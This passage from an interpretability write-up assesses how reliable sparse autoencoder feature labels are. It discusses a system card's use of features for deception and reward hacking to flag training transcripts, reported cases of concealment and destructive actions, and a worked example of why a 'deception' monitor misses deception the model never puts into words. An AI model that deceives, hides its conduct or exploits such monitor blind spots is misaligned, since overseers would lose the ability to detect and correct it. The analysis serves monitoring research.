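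A rule that used only automatic scores and fixed thresholds recognised 10% of the noisy features and classed 58% of them as well explained. The three researchers each recognised 67% to 87% in their sessions. So a reader who keeps only labels with high scores will still keep many that describe nothing coherent. However, each researcher's overall F1-score, at 0.37 to 0.41, barely exceeded the rule's 0.36. Combining all three raised it to 0.62, though this figure covers only features that at least one of them had examined by hand.

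Some faults in labels were visible only when two features were compared. Feature 13143 fires on words that begin with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which activates feature 13256 instead. Each label looks fine by itself. Feature 13143's failure to fire on "state" resembles the gap that Chanin and colleagues found for the word "short".

The order of reading also mattered. One researcher read the phrases that the three labels had in common before looking at the texts, and later reversed three judgements, which Kim and colleagues attribute to anchoring. Another wanted to type in new sentences to see whether the feature fired, but the tool couldn't do this.

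### Named features in a safety assessment

AI developers now use feature names when they assess their own models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview includes an analysis of the model's internals. According to *Section 4b*, a third-party summary, Anthropic identified sparse autoencoder features for concepts such as deception, distress and reward hacking (scoring well in training without doing the task as intended). An automated pipeline regularly sampled transcripts from the later part of training and flagged those in which such a feature reached its 99th percentile. It then grouped these transcripts and filtered them for worrying behaviour.

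*White-Box Interpretability*, another page of the same summary, describes a case where the model proposed emptying some files instead of deleting them, and a feature named "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active on words like "dishonest". The name helped Anthropic find a transcript worth reading, and a loose name is good enough for that, because anyone can see from the transcript what the model proposed. But the conclusion that the model represented its own action as shameful depends on the name being right, and a feature for the vocabulary of moral criticism would also fire on "dishonest". Testing the feature on a dictionary entry for the word, where nobody has done anything wrong, and on a confession that avoids moral language would help to tell the two apart.

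The filtering step checks the flags but not the feature names. It is essential because a percentile threshold always flags something. If Anthropic calculated the percentile over transcripts, each feature flags 1% of them, whatever they contain. If a behaviour occurs in one transcript in a thousand, at most a tenth of those flags can be correct.

The summary describes two further kinds of evidence. The first comes from activation verbalisers, which turn a model's activations into sentences. According to the summary, these may confabulate, but consistent mentions of a concept at several positions count as solid evidence. Consistency rules out random errors, but a verbaliser could still give the same wrong description wherever the same pattern occurs. The second is the finding that positive emotions reduce the model's deliberation and increase destructive actions. This effect is a reason to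 think that the internal pattern matters, even if its label is wrong.

TechRadar, a technology news site, reported that some of the behaviours Anthropic linked to these internal signals, such as "concealment", didn't always appear in the model's responses. A label needs the most testing beforehand in such cases, because the transcript may contain nothing to check it against.

### A hypothetical monitor

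Suppose that a developer builds a monitor on a feature named "deception", and that one text in 1,000 is deceptive. The feature has a recall of 0.6 and a false-positive rate of 1%. Over 100,000 texts, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Not deceptive | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,059 | 98,941 | 100,000 |

The monitor misses 40% of the deceptive texts, and only about 6% of the texts it flags are deceptive. It would be nearly useless as an alarm that stops the model automatically, but very useful to somebody looking for examples to study, because one in every 18 flagged texts would be deceptive, compared with one in 1,000 without the monitor. The label could even be somewhat wrong. If the feature really responded to talk of secrets, the reader would discover this from the first few dozen texts and could correct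 the label. Loose labels are therefore acceptable for browsing and forming hypotheses, where a person looks at the evidence before believing anything.

An inaccurate label matters more when you use the feature to change a model's behaviour, as the "alone" feature showed, although a few trial runs would reveal that kind of mistake.

The hardest claim to support is that a behaviour is absent. Suppose reviewers read every text the feature flags and find no deception. If the feature has a 40% chance of missing each deceptive text, independently of the others, the chance that it misses all of them is about 6% (0.4³) if there are three and under 3% if there are four. The reviewers could then be fairly confident that there were at most three deceptive texts.

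But misses are unlikely to be independent. The feature may fire only when a text discusses misleading someone, and so miss deception that the model doesn't mention. The recall of 0.6 would then mean that 60% of the test examples happened to discuss it. A model that never put its deception into words could deceive in all 100,000 texts without its deception ever activating the feature, and the reviewers would get the same clean result.

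A developer who wants to claim that deception is absent because a deception feature did not fire has to measure the feature's recall separately for each kind of deception that matters, using examples found without the feature. If the feature fires on all 59 of 59 randomly drawn examples of one kind, the developer can be 95% confident that its recall for that kind is at least 95%. These tests give no evidence about kinds of deception that nobody thought to include.
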